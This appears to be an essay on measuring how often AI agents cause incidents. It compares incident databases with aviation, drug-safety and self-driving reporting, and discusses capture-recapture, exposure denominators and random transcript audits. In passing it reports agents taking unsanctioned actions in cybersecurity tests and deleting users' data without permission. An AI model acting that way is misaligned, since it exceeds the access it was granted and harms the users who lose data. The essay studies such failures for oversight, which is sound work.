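| Reactions that researchers found | Share reported | Reactions per report |
|---|---|---|
| 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis in Canada | 4% | 25 |
| 80 cases of anaphylaxis | 47.5% | 2.1 |
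| 81 severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 71.6% | 1.4 |

Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away. It is hard to overlook, yet 96% of the Canadian episodes never reached the national scheme. Assuming that people report most severe events would have been badly wrong in Canada, though roughly right at the Australian centre.

The thorough search can also miss events. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) checked reports to the UK's Yellow Card scheme against hospital records. Across 20 types of reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital episodes. A reader of the Yellow Card data would have seen an empty or nearly empty category at 0%, although hospitals were treating patients for that reaction. The hospital records must have been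 incomplete or classified some cases differently where the figure reached 130%. If a search misses the same events that people fail to report, the true reporting probability is lower than the study suggests.

To estimate this for agents, researchers would have to examine every run in some set for harm, wait for any disclosures, and then look for each incident in the databases. AISI's review of its cybersecurity tests resembles the first step. It found ten runs with unsanctioned actions, only one of which had been revealed by a security alert, although an internal alert is only the start of the reporting process.

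The six data deletions by Claude, each described by a user in a single post on X, allow a crude check of the later steps. Even if none of the six is in the AI Incident Database, the sample is too small to rule out a reporting probability as high as 39%. That figure would apply only to deletions that a user had already noticed and made public.

Among AI systems, self-driving cars allow the best comparison between database records and actual incidents, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares those reports with the AI Incident Database's records from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had no self-driving incidents in 54% of months, but companies reported at least one collision to California in every month, including those.

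The database wasn't a good guide to the trend either. Its monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with California's, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing two months for news to reach the database raised the correlation to 0.20, which could still be chance. Different definitions explain some of the gap, since California counts minor bumps that the database's editors would probably leave out, and the database includes incidents in other states. The ratio of the two counts reflects these differences as well as p, so it can't be used alone to estimate p accurately.

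### Why aviation reports don't give a rate

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for US aviation, encourages reporting about as strongly as a voluntary system can. It offers anonymity, and people who report within ten days also get limited immunity from enforcement by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Even so, nobody knows what share of events is reported to the system. NASA explains in a notice with its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) that it receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their altitude. These may be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. The count is a lower bound, and NASA considers the system most valuable for its accounts of what happened and why.

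Comparisons between places are also unreliable. Near collisions may seem more common in one area because pilots there are more aware of the reporting system. For similar reasons, the FAA advises against using the reports to determine trends. Immunity and anonymity can raise p, but p is still unknown, and a confidential reporting system for AI developers would have the same limitation.

NASA also tried asking pilots directly, through a survey called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. A survey can reach pilots who would never file a report. It can also ask how many hours they flew, so that researchers can calculate a rate as well as a count. A National Academies committee that reviewed the project agreed that sample surveys can produce statistically valid rates. But it concluded that this survey's data should not be used to measure rates or trends, according to *Safety survey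 yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009).

A few pilots who misremembered or misunderstood a question could have changed a total drastically. Pilots reported 928 landings on a runway that another aircraft was occupying or crossing, and about 20 of the 240 pilots who reported any such landings accounted for more than half of them. For another type of event, 11 pilots accounted for 97% of the total. The National Academies committee also found that pilots had rounded their answers, which is common when people can't remember exact numbers.

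A survey of people who use agents could ask how many tasks they gave an agent last week, whether the agent deleted or changed anything without permission, and whether they told anyone outside their organisation. The last question would give a direct estimate of how often people disclose the incidents they notice. Asking about a single week should reduce memory errors, but measuring rare failures would then require a very large sample. The survey would also miss any incidents that users never noticed.

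### Comparing two incomplete lists

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, can also be applied to two lists of incidents.

Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 40, and 20 are on both. Half of B's incidents are also on A. If an incident on B is no more or less likely than any other to be on A, then A has about half of all incidents, and the total is 120. For lists of a and b incidents with m in common, the steps are:

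1. The share of B's incidents that are also on A is m/b.
2. A's share of all N incidents is a/N.
3. If the lists are independent, these shares should be about equal, so N = ab/m.

Here N is 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120. The two lists contain 80 different incidents between them, which leaves 40 on neither.

| | On B | Not on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Not on A | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 80 | 120 |

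The estimate also supplies the missing reporting probabilities, which are 50% for A and 33% for B.

AI incident databases are unlikely to meet the condition of independence, and this can make the estimate badly wrong. The next table applies the same formula to three invented cases in which the condition is not met.

| Situation | True total | Size of lists | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
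| Both lists draw on the same news | 120 | 60 and 40 | 32 | 75 |
| A further 880 incidents can't reach either list | 1,000 | 60 and 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Both lists favour severe incidents | 1,000 | 59 and 59 | About 32 | About 108 |

When both lists copy the same news stories, they overlap more, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many incidents are missing. In the first row, the formula gives an estimate of seven incidents on neither list, when the true number is 52. In the second row, 880 incidents went unnoticed and had no effect on either list, so the estimate is the same as if they had never happened.

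The result in the last row can occur even if the lists share no sources. It assumes that each list independently catches 80% of 50 severe incidents and 2% of 950 minor ones. The overlap consists almost entirely of severe incidents, so the estimate leaves out most of the minor ones. Estimating the two groups separately would fix this in theory, but the lists would usually share no minor incidents, so the formula would divide by zero.

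Dependence can also make an estimate too high. If one database covers English-language news and another covers Portuguese, they may share few incidents simply because they use different sources. With three or more lists, analysts can allow for some of the dependence between them, but no number of lists can reveal incidents that could never be recorded in any of them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the duplicates they merged in the Agent Incident Registry have the same limitation.

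Two real searches show how far capture-recapture could underestimate the total. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* looked for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found six involving individuals in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD's monitor. If all three were among the six, capture-recapture would give a total of six, with none missing. The same paper estimates from usage figures that about 4 million conversations met its definition. Most presumably led to no injury that a journalist could report, so they had almost no chance of reaching either database.

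For agents, a better pair of lists would be a company's customer complaints and the incidents that auditors find in a random sample of its logs. These lists would more plausibly be independent, because the auditors' choice of runs wouldn't depend on whether anyone had complained.

### Estimating exposure

To turn an incident count into a rate, an analyst also needs a measure of exposure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, offers a procedure for comparing two periods when good exposure figures don't exist.

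The analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period, using direct measurements if they exist, combinations of partial sources if they don't, and a range from experts as a last resort. If the top of the experts' range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst gives no estimate. Otherwise, the analyst divides the growth in harm by the growth in exposure to see whether each use is becoming more or less dangerous.

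An analyst who doesn't know p, the probability that an incident is reported, can still estimate how the incident rate changed between periods if p stayed the same. The expected number of reports is exposure × incident rate × p, so a constant p cancels out when the analyst divides one year's reports by the previous year's. Suppose reports double while use quadruples. If p stayed constant, the incident rate has halved. If p also doubled, the rate has fallen to a quarter of its earlier value.

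This doesn't work for an empty category, because zero reports in both years would mean dividing zero by zero. Also, p has not been constant for agents. Companies disclosed many old incidents between July and September 2026, so comparing that period with the previous summer would mix changes in agents with changes in disclosure.

Mengesha and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. They start from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combine this rate with ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of users in the US and the market shares of other chatbots.

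| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded harmfully | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm grew, but the chance of harm in each conversation fell by almost half. After allowing roughly for uncertainty in the inputs, the model gives a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation didn't, 10% that harm per conversation rose, and 32% that the trends are too unclear to classify.

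The falling rate, however, comes from OpenAI's own figures rather than an independent finding. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the total by how often OpenAI said its models gave undesirable answers. The rate fell because OpenAI reported that its newer models did better, and the calculation assumes that other companies' chatbots improved in the same way.

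The public figures are even less suitable for agents. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025, but this doesn't show how many of them let it act through tools, or how often. OpenAI's tens of millions of monitored trajectories are a real denominator, but only for its internal coding agents. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the number of stars (public bookmarks) on eight software projects and gives older stars less weight. The same could be done for open-source agents, but a star doesn't show whether the person who gave it ever ran the software, or how many times.

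The right denominator also depends on the harm. If agents wrongly delete files in 20 of 10 million runs, the rate is two per million. But if agents had permission to delete files in only 200,000 of those runs, the rate among those 200,000 is 100 per million. A company could lower the first figure just by running more agents without that permission. Useful exposure data would therefore include the number of runs, what the agents had permission to do and how many consequential actions they took.

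Exposure is especially hard to estimate for attacks. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't declare their activity and failed attempts go unreported. Counting an agent's users is a poor way to estimate how often someone tried to hijack it.

### Auditing a random sample of runs

A random audit can measure the incident rate without relying on complaints. A company or an outside auditor takes a random sample of the company's agent runs from a given period, and reviewers read each sampled transcript for failures.

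If reviewers find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with a correction for failures they miss. When reviewers recognise a share s of failures, the audit needs about 3/(rs) transcripts to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r. For example, if reviewers recognise 60% of failures, showing that the rate is below one run in 10,000 requires 3 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.6) = 50,000 transcripts, compared with 30,000 for perfect reviewers. At ten minutes each, reading 50,000 transcripts would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly a year for five people.

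If the audit finds failures, it can also be used to estimate the reporting probability, p. Suppose the 50,000 transcripts come from 10 million runs and reviewers find six failures. Correcting for the ones they missed gives an estimate of ten in the sample, or 2,000 in all 10 million runs. If a public database has four of these, p is about 0.2%. Because the reviewers found only six, the true total could plausibly be from about 700 to 4,400, but even that range would be far more informative than a guess.

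Auditors can measure the reviewers' accuracy by adding transcripts with known failures. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 69%. A cautious auditor would use 50% and read 60,000 transcripts. Artificial failures may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case even 50% would be too high.

Reviewers may also flag harmless runs by mistake. If they do this for one harmless run in 1,000, they will wrongly flag about 50 of the 50,000. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, they will correctly flag only about three. The audit will greatly overstate the failure rate unless someone rechecks every flagged run.

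Automated monitors can reduce the cost of auditing by screening every run, but auditors still need to sample the runs the monitor cleared. Suppose a monitor clears 10 million runs, and reviewers who never make mistakes read 3,000 of them and find no failures. The monitor could still have missed up to 10,000 failures.

Privacy makes these audits difficult, since transcripts may contain contracts, source code or medical details. Removing names would protect customers, but auditors could then not see that an agent had sent a contract to the wrong client. A better option is for auditors to work inside the company and publish only the number of runs they sampled, the failures they found and the share of planted failures they caught. If banks and hospitals are more likely than other customers to forbid the model's vendor from keeping their logs, auditors will learn little about their agents from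 the vendor's logs.

A larger sample won't reveal failures that don't show up in a transcript, such as a message sent to the wrong client when two are called Anna. To find these, reviewers would need to ask the employee what the agent was supposed to do, or ask the recipient whether they expected the message.

### Reporting rules that would help

New reporting rules can raise p, and some can also make it easier to measure. California requires self-driving car companies to report both collisions and the miles they drive each year, and they face penalties if they don't comply. The state can therefore calculate collisions per mile. A rule that required reports of agent incidents, but not of how much people use agents, would add to the count of incidents but leave the rate unknown.

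*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes extending the EU's reporting duty to all types of AI incident, with a common taxonomy and deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. The taxonomy would make misfiling easier to correct, and the deadlines would shorten the delay between a company discovering an incident and reporting it, but neither would show how many incidents the company failed to discover.

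A wider reporting duty would also distort comparisons over time. If it raised the reporting probability from 2% to 40%, the number of reports would rise twentyfold even if the number of failures stayed the same. Differences between industries can be misleading for the same reason. If hospitals had to report agent failures and law firms didn't, hospitals' agents would look worse. Kumar and colleagues mention that a public database of data breaches carries a warning that legal requirements skew which breaches it contains.

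The same public-health paper suggests rewarding companies that disclose near misses, for example with protection from liability. Near misses can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. But because there is no injured party who might complain, a voluntary system would depend almost entirely on companies' willingness to report. Experience in aviation suggests that such reports would be good evidence of how agents fail but a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

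Software could count some near misses without anyone deciding to report them. For example, a permission check can record how many deletions an agent requests and how many of those requests are blocked. Auditors would still have to sample the blocked requests, because some would be legitimate. This would give a rate of attempts, which couldn't be converted into a rate of harm without knowing how often the check fails.

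Mandatory reporting and random audits work best for different failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million runs has a 0.5% chance of appearing in an audit of 50,000 runs, but if it closes an airport, mandatory reporting would almost certainly catch it. An audit is better for finding a small error that happens in one run in 1,000 and no customer notices, provided the reviewers can recognise it.
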